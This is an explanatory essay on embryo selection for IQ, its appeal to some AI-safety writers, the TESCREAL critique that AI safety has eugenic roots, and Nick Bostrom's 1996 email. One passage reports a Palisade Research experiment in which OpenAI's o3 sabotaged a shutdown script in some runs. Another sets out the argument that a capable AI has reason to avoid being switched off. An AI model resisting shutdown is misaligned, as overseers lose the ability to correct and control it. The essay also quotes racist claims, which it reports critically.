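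Public opinion is another obstacle. *Iterated embryo selection*, a longer version of the forum's entry, lists surveys in which between 13 and 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compared this with attitudes to IVF, which improved sharply after the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

### How many IQ points?

Suppose a couple has several embryos and chooses the one with the highest polygenic score for intelligence. The gain is the difference between that child's expected IQ and that of a child from one of the couple's embryos chosen at random. The gain depends on how accurate the score is, how much the embryos differ and how many there are.

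IQ has a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. If a score predicts a share R² of the variance in IQ, its predictions for unrelated people have a standard deviation of 15 × √R². Embryos from the same parents differ less, because only about half of a population's genetic variance occurs within families, through the random mix of genes each child receives. The predictions for one couple's embryos therefore have a standard deviation of about 15 × √(R²/2).

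The number of embryos enters through E(n), the average value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the mean. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. So:

expected gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to an R² of 0.5, which gives the embryos' predicted IQs a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points. The best of two gains 4.2 points and the best of a thousand 24.3. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, because improvements on the best one so far become rarer and smaller as embryos are added.

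No score available in 2014 came close to that accuracy. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a score that predicted 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ among 919 young Greek men. For that score, the formula gives a gain of 3.4 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.6 with five, about the number a typical IVF cycle yields. The researchers also simulated embryos by recombining real people's genomes, and obtained gains of about 3 points for ten embryos and 2.5 for five.

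Even these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer well known among rationalists, extends Shulman and Bostrom's analysis and allows for embryos that do not. If a score captured the whole effect of common genetic variants, which Branwen put at 33 per cent of the variance, choosing from ten embryos would gain about 9 points. With the best score available in 2016, the gain would have been about 3. But some embryos are abnormal, some do not survive freezing and others fail to implant or miscarry, so the couple may get their third or fourth choice. Using records from two groups of IVF patients, Branwen estimated a realistic gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points.

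*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev, gives a lower ceiling for the gain in IQ. A large study of siblings suggested that even an ideal score built from common genetic variants would predict only 14 per cent of the variance in IQ. From this, Gusev calculated that selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 6 points. For comparison, a person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points between two tests a month apart.

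Companies now claim more than that. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, presented a model that it says explains about 19 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability within families. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports the company's figure of 14.3 points for ten embryos, but explains that this is the expected difference between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. Since the lowest is as far below average as the highest is above it, the difference is twice the gain over an average embryo. The company estimates this gain at 7.2 points, almost exactly what the formula gives.

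| Share of IQ variance predicted | Source of the figure | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Shulman and Bostrom, hypothetical | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| 33% | *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, ceiling | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 19% | Nucleus, from Radar Digital | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 14% | Gusev, ceiling | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 4.3% | Karavani and colleagues, measured | 2.6 | 3.4 |

*Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) reports that a scientist at Herasight, a rival company, promised customers an even larger gain of up to 9 IQ points. With ten embryos, the formula gives 9 points only if the score predicts about 30 per cent of the variance, though with twenty embryos 21 per cent would be enough.

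Oddly, a score on sale in 2026 beats Gusev's ceiling, and the tests may be part of the explanation. Many of these studies use data from UK Biobank, a British health database whose reasoning test takes two minutes, and a short test is a noisy measure of intelligence. Correcting for that noise raises a score's apparent accuracy, and ceilings calculated from the same short test will be too low. It is reasonable to think that the best scores have improved a good deal since 2019, and that an average gain of 5 to 7 points is possible in principle for a couple with plenty of healthy embryos. No company has checked this against the IQs of children born from selected embryos.

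### Smarter people as an answer to AI risk

Someone who expects AI to become dangerous might want smarter people for two reasons. Smarter people might solve the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI do what people want. They might also provide some of the benefits that people hope to get from superintelligent machines, such as cures and scientific discoveries, which would make it easier not to build the machines.

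MIRI discussed the first reason early on. In *New Paper* (2013), a post announcing Shulman and Bostrom's work, it called iterated embryo selection strategically important for "Friendly AI", its term at the time for safe and beneficial AI. MIRI wrote that this might be the only way, apart from copying human brains into computers, to raise human intelligence enough to change the odds that Friendly AI would be built before an arbitrary AI.

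But MIRI did not know whether the change would be for the better. Smarter people might be wiser and more careful, but they might also build dangerous AI sooner. Many teams can work separately on making AI more capable, but safety work seemed to MIRI harder to divide, so more brilliant people could speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work.

In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky doubted that human intelligence could be enhanced enough to compete with AI before AI was developed. He thought building AI would be easier, just as building a Boeing 747 would be easier than gradually enlarging a living bird until it was as big and fast as one. He also did not expect anyone to stop AI research while biologists worked on enhancement.

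Eliezer Yudkowsky now puts more hope in human enhancement, because he has come to think that governments must stop the AI race. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. They suggest making people smarter as one way to use the time a ban would gain, since today's researchers do not seem able to solve alignment. Their proposal is for human enhancement in general and does not depend on embryo selection.

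The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent seven years at MIRI, co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes technologies for choosing or changing children's genes. Benson-Tilsen told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that smarter humans were among our best hopes against dangerous AI. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, Benson-Tilsen compared ways of producing many people more intelligent than almost anyone alive, including brain implants, drugs and several kinds of genetic selection, and judged the genetic methods most promising. Benson-Tilsen has also described how such people might increase the risk from AI, much as MIRI did in 2013.

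Supporters do not think present-day embryo selection is enough. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous GeneSmith and a co-author, estimates that selecting from ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points, and selecting from two hundred only 11.5. It concludes that adding more embryos will not produce "superbabies" and argues for gene editing instead.

The case for enhancement depends on what holds alignment research back. If the problem needs a few insights that only extraordinarily intelligent people could have, as Yudkowsky tends to think, even a small number of them would help a great deal. If researchers mainly need time, money, access to the leading models or the cooperation of rival companies and governments, a cleverer generation would help much less. Very clever people also might not choose safety work. The people building the most powerful AI systems are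 already very clever, and many of them know the arguments about AI's dangers.

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety researchers on genetic enhancement. The published support for it comes mostly from people around MIRI and LessWrong, and many people in those circles think it is too slow to matter. Government safety institutes and the safety teams of the large AI companies test models, monitor their behaviour and study how they work internally, and none has a known programme on human genetics. Support for genetic enhancement is therefore probably a minority position in AI safety, though two of the field's best-known writers hold a version of it.

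### Links to the companies and conferences

The clearest organisational connection is the Reproductive Frontiers Summit, which the Berkeley Genomics Project held in June 2025 for scientists, companies and others interested in embryo selection and gene editing. The organiser was a former MIRI researcher with a stated interest in AI risk. The summit took place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference campus run by the same organisation as LessWrong, though the venue alone is weak evidence of a connection because Lighthaven also rents rooms to outside groups. The project announced another summit for June 2026.

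The funding of embryo-screening companies is a weaker connection. Peter Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, has invested in Nucleus, and his foundation gave MIRI more than a million dollars in MIRI's earlier years. But Thiel has since become a scornful critic of people who want to slow AI down, and nothing suggests that the investment in Nucleus was related to AI safety. Herasight has a stronger tie to the dispute over liberal eugenics, because it has employed Jonathan Anomaly, who wrote *Defending Eugenics*.

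Rationalist writers have also given the companies publicity. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 post on Scott Alexander's widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, described Herasight's disease scores as the most impressive yet and estimated the gain from its IQ predictor at 6 to 9 points. Many people in AI safety read Alexander, and the favourable post shows interest in Herasight's product, but it does not make the company part of the field.

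*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a software engineer's essay about the rationalist community, refers to "a program for breeding smarter children, promoted by an AI institute". If the institute is MIRI, the description is too strong. There is no evidence that MIRI has run a breeding programme. Its staff described iterated embryo selection and discussed its uses, and its leaders now recommend making people smarter, but its 2013 post took no position on whether the technique would do more good than harm.

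### Accuracy and side effects

Parents can infer little about their own child from an average gain. If a score predicts only 19 per cent of the variance in IQ, a child's IQ could easily be 25 points above or below the prediction. Karavani and colleagues consider a more favourable case, in which doctors can predict IQ as accurately as genes allow and the child of average parents has an expected gain of 6 points. The child would still have about a one in four chance of scoring below the population average.

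They also tested selection on height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. Their height score predicted 24 per cent of the variance, more than Nucleus claims for intelligence. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families. In five, that child was shorter than the family average. By chance, the highest scorer would be the tallest in about three of 28 families of that size, so the score does work, but less reliably than a customer might expect from an advertisement that says "Have a taller baby".

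The scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most participants in the underlying studies are European. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, in which Karavani's colleagues explain their results, adds that parents who select for intelligence may unknowingly select for other risks, because genetic variants associated with higher intelligence are also associated with anorexia and autism. Parents could screen for those conditions too, but the more traits they select on, the less they gain on each.

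The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that polygenic screening lacks enough evidence of safety and efficacy for clinics to offer it, and that selection for intelligence or height is outside reproductive medicine. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, found that the company Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. It recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. Scientists are divided, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026), although professional bodies have called the services premature.

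Supporters can accept much of this. A gain that is uncertain for one family becomes predictable across thousands, which matters to someone who wants a more capable population. The scores are also improving. Shai Carmi, the senior author of the 2019 study, expected larger gains for IQ within about twenty years, according to Progress Educational Trust's *genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*. This reply is a stronger argument for raising intelligence in general than for reducing AI risk, because adding a few points to the average would do very little to reduce that risk.

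### Disability and the purpose of selection

Adrienne Asch objected to judging a future child by one trait, and her objection also applies to ranking embryos by predicted IQ. Intelligence is an especially sensitive trait because of the history of the sterilisation laws. A polygenic score would do little to prevent severe intellectual disability, which usually comes from a single mutation, an extra chromosome or an injury. It mostly ranks embryos within the normal range, so parents who use it are saying that even an ordinary child could be better.

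Defenders of selection reply that choosing one embryo over another harms no one alive, and that people can value intelligence without despising those who have less of it. Parents already pay for good schools and avoid alcohol in pregnancy with the same aim. When Herasight announced its intelligence score in 2025, it also published a long ethical defence of screening. Fechtel is more worried about pressure on parents, because a couple who refuse such a test may feel they have failed their child.

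The AI argument for enhancement is harder to defend as a matter of private choice. Parents who want a bright child are thinking of that child's life, but someone who wants many more brilliant people because civilisation needs them is trying to change the population. Supporters such as Benson-Tilsen want to leave the decisions to parents, but it is still fair to call the argument eugenic in aim, as long as the critic does not imply coercion or racism. A child conceived to help with alignment would also grow up with other people's expectations, although parents could not make the child work on it.

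### Inequality

Genetic selection may widen the gap between rich and poor. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that intelligence predictions for embryos cost roughly $6,000 to $50,000, on top of the price of IVF. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, warns that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others cannot have. The predictions are also less accurate outside European populations, which adds an ethnic inequality to the economic one.

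With today's scores, a gain of 5 points for the few families who use IVF and pay for the test would hardly affect who gets the best jobs, and expensive schooling probably does more. The worry becomes serious if iterated selection or editing ever works, because the first users could gain more in one generation than any school could provide, and their children could pass much of it on. Supporters answer that governments could pay for the procedure, as some already pay for IVF, and that new technologies usually get cheaper. Neither answer helps much with the first generation. In Britain the question is mostly hypothetical, because the law allows embryo screening only to prevent serious disease.

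### Timing

The greatest difficulty for the AI argument is that children take a long time to grow up. Duncan quotes a note that the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, in which he said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A child from an embryo selected that month would be three years old by then. Iterated selection would take longer, since it needs eggs and sperm made from stem cells. According to the forum's entry, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus do not expect the first birth from such cells until the 2030s. That child would not be ready for a research career until the 2050s.

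Supporters have three answers. Some think advanced AI will arrive much later than Coxon's colleagues expect, or that somebody should prepare in case it does. Others would rather enhance adults, which would avoid the wait, but nobody knows how to edit enough genes in a living brain or whether doing so would raise an adult's intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a ban lasting decades. If governments could agree on such a ban and enforce it, ordinary researchers would also have decades to work on alignment, so the case for genetic enhancement would depend on believing that they would still fail.

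## Does the argument that AI safety has eugenic roots succeed?

Gebru and Torres make the fullest version of the argument in *The TESCREAL bundle*, a paper published in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. They ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at almost any mental work, and argue that the ambition comes from the eugenics tradition. They include the safety movement because they think the people who want AGI and the people who fear it belong to one community, so they target OpenAI as much as MIRI.

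Torres is a former longtermist, while Gebru had disliked effective altruism as an outsider. In Truthdig's 2023 discussion *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said she had been surprised to find "a direct link to eugenics".

### The steps of the argument

In outline, Gebru and Torres argue as follows:

1. First-wave eugenicists, who tried to control which people had children, developed transhumanism. Transhumanism became part of a second wave, which would improve people directly through technology, and the other TESCREAL movements are closely tied to it. They all "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics".
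2. The movements share members, organisations and donors, so it makes sense to treat them as one bundle.
3. They share an ideal. They prize intelligence, and they expect superintelligent machines to bring either paradise or extinction.
4. The discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists, such as racism and contempt for disabled people, are "pervasive" among them today.
5. People with these beliefs drive the race to build AGI. The race therefore serves eugenic ideals and harms marginalised groups, while the companies talk about safety to avoid answering for the harm.

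Gebru and Torres concede that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI" holds these views (quoted in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's 2025 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute).

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument. They say a program that reads X-rays can be tested because its purpose is known, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine meant to do everything. They call such systems "unscoped" and therefore unsafe, and urge researchers to work on defined tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also opposes making AGI the field's goal, partly because researchers do not agree on what it means. Neither argument depends on a link between AI and eugenics. Many AI safety researchers already accept part of Gebru and Torres's argument, because they also doubt that tests can show a general system to be safe.

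The historical argument mixes claims about the past, about what people in the field believe now and about what AI companies do, and these need different evidence. Letters, membership lists and early publications can show that one movement descends from another, but a critic would need surveys or a fair sample of recent writing to show what people in the field believe now. To show a present effect, the critic has to find a product, decision or policy that would have been different without the eugenic inheritance.

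### Ancestry

The first link, from eugenics to transhumanism, holds for ideas but not for institutions. The second, from transhumanism to AI safety, is weaker than the acronym TESCREAL suggests. The movements closest to AI safety are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which make up the last four letters. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that "the real part does not have to be transhumanist", though she added that longtermists seemed very much like transhumanists. Effective altruism also owes more to Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine relief than to Julian Huxley.

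Eugenic roots are also very common. Educated people in Britain and America took eugenics seriously for decades, and it influenced much of what they founded. Galton developed correlation and regression while studying heredity. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, each held a chair of eugenics at University College London. Madison Grant, whose racist book *The Passing of the Great Race* the Nazis admired, helped to save California's redwoods and found the Bronx Zoo. Statistics and American wildlife conservation both have more direct and better-documented links to eugenics than AI safety does. If such links were enough to discredit a field, they would also discredit wildlife conservation and the statistics used in drug trials.

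### Members and money

Torres said the acronym was meant to save words. While drafting the paper, Torres and their co-author kept having to repeat that Bostrom was a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. He was also a close colleague of Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist. Cosmists hope that our descendants will spread through space and re-engineer the universe.

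The funding overlaps too. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped run. Elon Musk and Sam Altman cited the dangers of AI as a reason for starting OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, led the first large investment in Anthropic. Gebru and Torres are right about this, and it ought to embarrass the safety movement that people who feared AGI helped start the companies racing to build it.

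It is harder to show that ideology keeps the race going. Companies and their investors now expect to make a great deal of money from AI, and governments want the economic and military advantages. Those incentives would remain even if every transhumanist left the industry.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, thinks the label is useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about a lot.

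Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Transhumanists also disagree about the danger. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that he did not accept what he called the "scary idea" of Yudkowsky's institute. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) defends transhumanism and dismisses the belief that advanced AI will exterminate us as "unsupported nonsense". We therefore cannot infer from someone's membership in one of these movements that they expect AI to escape human control.

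Torres answers that the "doomers" and the "accelerationists" both imagine digital, immortal beings colonising space, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. This is a fair description of Yudkowsky and Andreessen, but not of an engineer at a government institute who checks whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, and who may have no opinion about colonising space.

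*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) puts the criticism better by separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, just as people can agree that justice matters and disagree about what is just. The ideas that critics call TESCREAL belong to one conception, which includes a definite view of AGI's place in history. Someone who finds that view repellent has a reason to develop another conception of safety rather than give up on making AI safe.

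### Attitudes and effects

Torres described the first article in the Truthdig series as "just kind of cataloging some of the more egregious and shocking instances". Such a catalogue can show that some prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, but not that racist attitudes are pervasive. Nobody has counted the longtermists who said nothing of the kind, or compared longtermists with other groups, such as economists or technology workers.

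Some of the examples are also weak. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, one piece of evidence is that Extropians worried in 1996 that the press would brand them "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi", but people can fear an accusation whether or not it is true. Torres also cites Singer's defence of infanticide for some disabled babies. Many disabled people find Singer's view abhorrent, but he bases it on suffering and on what makes someone a person, not on improving heredity.

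A scoring system described by Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, is more telling. Cremer says that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a measure of people's value to the movement that deducted points for an IQ of 100 and awarded them only above 120. If Cremer's account is right, someone there was ranking people by IQ, a measure eugenicists favoured, though the purpose was to assess potential recruits rather than to decide who should have children.

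Defenders call this guilt by association, the mistake of blaming people for the views of those around them. The objection is sound when a critic infers that a researcher is racist from the views of a donor or a colleague. It is weaker when the critic cites the views of leaders, since a movement chooses whom to honour. Torres replies that the examples "show up everywhere" once you start looking, but a count is still needed to show how common they are.

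The evidence for present effects is weaker still. Gebru and Torres point to large models' energy use, poorly documented data and the exploitation of workers. These problems are real, but a company whose managers had never heard of transhumanism could cause all of them by trying to build large models cheaply. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) uses the eugenic lineage to explain why safety researchers rarely write about race, though a simple division of labour with AI ethics would also explain it. Nobody seems to have checked whether safety researchers with no ties to the TESCREAL movements write about race more often, which would be one way to choose between the explanations.

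### When an origin counts against a belief

The genetic fallacy, which has nothing to do with genes, is the mistake of rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of information about molecules, but chemists later tested the idea and found that it was right.

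A bad origin matters when a belief has no other support. Suppose a man discovers that he thinks his neighbour is a thief only because a hypnotist planted the thought. He should stop believing it, though he has not learned that the neighbour is honest. In 2011 the philosopher Guy Kahane set out the general form of these "debunking" arguments. The premises are that some process explains why a person holds a belief and that this process does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. The belief may still be true, and independent evidence can justify it again.

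Studying history can also uncover a harmful assumption that people still rely on. In the 1850s Samuel Cartwright, a doctor who defended slavery, reported that Black people had a smaller lung capacity than white people. The historian Lundy Braun has traced how this idea was built into the spirometer, the device doctors use to measure breathing. Well into this century, spirometer software adjusted results by race, so a Black patient with damaged lungs could appear healthy. The American Thoracic Society recommended ending the adjustment in 2023. Cartwright's motives gave doctors a good reason to check the adjustment, though they did not prove it was wrong.

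### The measure of intelligence

In AI, the idea of intelligence is the best candidate for a harmful assumption of this kind. Alfred Binet designed his test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed help, and American eugenicists such as Henry Goddard used it to label people "feeble-minded". AI researchers have since borrowed from the psychologists who study IQ. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence. One came from a 1994 statement by Linda Gottfredson, signed by 52 researchers, that supported several claims in *The Bell Curve* and reported average IQs by race. Microsoft researchers used the same definition in 2023 when they said the language model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI.

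Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program.

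The formula has no term for heredity or race, but it puts every agent on a single scale, as IQ tests do with people. That may be a mistake, since an AI system can be very good at one task and poor at another that people find easier. But the case for worrying about AI does not depend on a single scale. A system would be dangerous if it were good enough at planning, breaking into computers and deceiving people, whatever its general intelligence.

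Eugenicists also tended to assume that abler people were better people. Galton wrote of a person's "civic worth", which combined ability with character. In his main argument about AI, Bostrom denies that the two go together. His 2012 "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. Someone who shared the eugenicists' assumption would have less reason to fear a superintelligent machine.

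### The forecast that AI may escape control

The fear of losing control of machines is older than the transhumanist movement. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines might come to rule us. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to share the fear after long careers in machine learning. To debunk the belief by its origins, a critic would have to show that all these people reached it unreliably.

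Readers can also judge the reasoning behind AI safety directly. Companies train AI systems by rewarding behaviour and cannot directly specify the systems' goals. A capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then achieve that goal. If it were better than people at planning and persuasion, they might be unable to stop it. Any of these steps could be wrong, but none depends on claims about heredity, race or a posthuman utopia.

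Experiments can test some of the steps. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, warned several models that a script was about to shut them down and told them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. The set-up was artificial. People disagree about what the result means, but the history of eugenics cannot settle the question.

Gebru and Torres's comparison with religion gives stronger grounds for scepticism. People who hope for paradise and fear doom have often been sure that the end was near. Globaia notes that Yudkowsky once predicted that the singularity, the point at which self-improving AI transforms the world, would come in 2025. Friends and funders can also make a belief hard to give up. These are good reasons to discount the confidence of people in those circles, especially about dates, but much weaker reasons to ignore an experiment that anyone can repeat.

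### "Digital eugenics" and the books of 2025

Torres extended the charge in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025). According to Torres, the old eugenicists wanted some groups to dominate others within the human species, while transhumanists such as Thiel apparently want to create a new species. "Digital eugenicists" would do without biology altogether, by uploading their minds or building AIs to replace us. Torres objects that an uploaded mind would not be you, because one copy could run in France and another in China, and you cannot be in both places at once.

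Torres says some people want AI to replace humans, and cites as evidence a 2025 San Francisco symposium called "Worthy Successor", organised by the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella. Torres also quotes the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out.

The wish to replace humanity deserves criticism, but "eugenics" is a poor name for it. Uploading your own mind has nothing to do with heredity and little in common with Virginia's forced sterilization of Carrie Buck. The charge also fits AI safety badly, because most people who worry about losing control of AI are trying to prevent the outcome that Torres condemns. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want to ban the machines that could bring it about. Torres can answer that some people in AI safety object only to a bad successor and would welcome a good one. That is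 a reasonable criticism of their hopes for the distant future, but it does not make their warning less likely to be true.

Ćirković uses examples from evolution to answer the fear of replacement. Complex cells did not drive bacteria to extinction, and birds prospered alongside mammals, so new kinds of mind need not mean the end of humans. But *Homo sapiens* once shared the planet with several other human species, all of which are now extinct.

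Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, took up the theme in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He treats AI utopias, AI doom and space colonies as parts of one "ideology of technological salvation". He discusses the longtermists' links to eugenics, but also argues that much of the promised technology will not work as its promoters expect. The second argument is a better challenge to the forecast, because if Becker is right about the technology, the forecast is wrong whatever its origins.

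Jennifer Szalai praised Becker's book in the New York Times. Ćirković, who once edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom, calls Becker's a "highly polemical" and ideologically charged pamphlet. He argues that no future is possible, including the one Becker wants, unless humanity manages extinction risks. This is true of real risks, but Becker does not think runaway AI is one of them, and Ćirković is almost as scornful of AI doom.

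In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna connect the idea of general intelligence to race science and treat AI's boosters and doomers as holding two versions of the same view. Bender has written with Gebru, and Hanna works at the institute Gebru founded, so their book develops an argument they share with her and doesn't independently confirm it. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) tells the story of OpenAI largely as one of ambition, money and power, which suggests that the race to build AGI can be explained without eugenics.

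### Truth and trust

Brennan argues that the underlying disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years. Even Torres does not think that advanced technology is safe. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if" at the current rate of development, and notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research. But Brennan also says that Torres's critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress". This too is an argument from origins, and it does not show that the critique is wrong.

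Some of what Gebru and Torres say about the past is right. Transhumanists inherited ideas from eugenicists. A small, closely connected group shaped the early AI safety movement, and some of its members and donors helped start the race for AGI. But there is no proof that eugenic attitudes are pervasive in AI safety or that eugenic ideals drive the race today. None of this changes how likely AI is to escape human control.

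A link to eugenics may still affect how far people should trust those who make the forecast. An expert can check the argument about AI regardless of who invented it, but a minister without the time or training to do so has to rely on other people's judgement. If one of those people has misread the evidence on race and intelligence, the minister has a reason to ask for a second opinion.

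## What happened over Nick Bostrom's 1996 email?

In 1996 Nick Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, joined a discussion on the Extropians' email list about offensive ways of speaking. He wrote that he liked an "uncompromisingly objective" style, and that he found correct statements more appealing the more repugnant they were. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", a sentence he said he liked and thought was true.

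The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* quotes Bostrom's explanation. He wrote that he did not dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly. From what he had read, he thought they probably had a lower average IQ than mankind in general, and he thought IQ was closely related to what people mean by "smart" and "stupid". He said he might be wrong about the facts. He wrote that most people would hear the sentence as a declaration of hatred, and he wrote out such a declaration, including a racial slur for Black people in full. According to Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, he added that it was laudable to get people used to offensive truths, but that anyone who tried might suffer for it.

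Bostrom used the slur to illustrate how others would misunderstand him, although he could have made the point without it. The claim about intelligence was his own. He did not say what caused the supposed difference, so the email does not show that he was a racial hereditarian.

Bostrom says he apologised to the list within 24 hours. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, and later accounts rely on his statement for this.

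### The apology of January 2023

By 2023 Bostrom was an Oxford professor and director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he had founded there in 2005. Émile Torres found the email in the list's archive. Bostrom heard that it was about to come out and published it himself, with a statement dated 9 January. According to Habiba Banu's *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* (2023), Anders Sandberg, an FHI colleague and another former Extropian, linked to the statement on Twitter on 11 January.

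Bostrom begins *Apology for an Old Email* by describing the list as an unmoderated forum where good ideas mixed with "outright offensive stuff". He says it would probably have been best if everyone had forgotten all of it, and he fears that people will pick out the worst parts and use them in "smear campaigns". He then quotes the email and calls it disgusting. He says that it "does not accurately represent my views, then or now", describes the use of the slur as repulsive and apologises "unreservedly".

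It is unclear how much of the email Bostrom's 2023 statement covers. It certainly covers the slur and the tone. But in 1996 he also restated his claim in calmer language, as a probable difference in average IQ, which reads like something he believed. In 2023 he did not say that he had never believed it, or when he stopped. The Daily Beast noted at the time that he did not explicitly apologise for what he had said about IQ.

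Bostrom says that some people get worse schooling, food and medical care than others, and that this injustice produces unequal outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He lists charities to which he has given money, among them GiveDirectly, the Black Health Alliance and the Iodine Global Network. The last is relevant to his argument because a lack of iodine in early life can harm a child's mental development. He then asks whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, and answers that this is not his area of expertise, that he has no particular interest in it, and that he would leave others to debate whether genetic or epigenetic factors "play any role" in addition to the environment.

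Bostrom says he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". He recalls the atrocities committed in its name, and points out that some bioethicists use the word so broadly that it includes ordinary genetic screening of IVF embryos. He favours wide parental choice, including some uses that would count as enhancement rather than treatment, and cites several of his own publications on the subject.

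### Evasive or accurate?

Many readers thought the statement was mainly meant to protect Bostrom. Banu called it "defensively couched" because Bostrom stressed the email's age, other people's bad posts and his fear of being smeared, which Banu thought showed a lack of ownership. Another member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, wrote in *[Linkpost] Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* that it read like damage control and showed little thought for the people Bostrom was apologising to. The criticism has some merit, because outside the quoted email Bostrom mentions Black people only in the name of one charity.

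The same member heard the passage on genes as a "dog-whistle", a phrase that sounds harmless to most people but signals agreement to a few. Nobody can tell from the text whether Bostrom meant it that way. He had made no claim about genes in 1996, so he could have retracted what he said without discussing them. Readers who wanted to know whether he still thought Black people were less intelligent instead found him declining to answer a question about genes.

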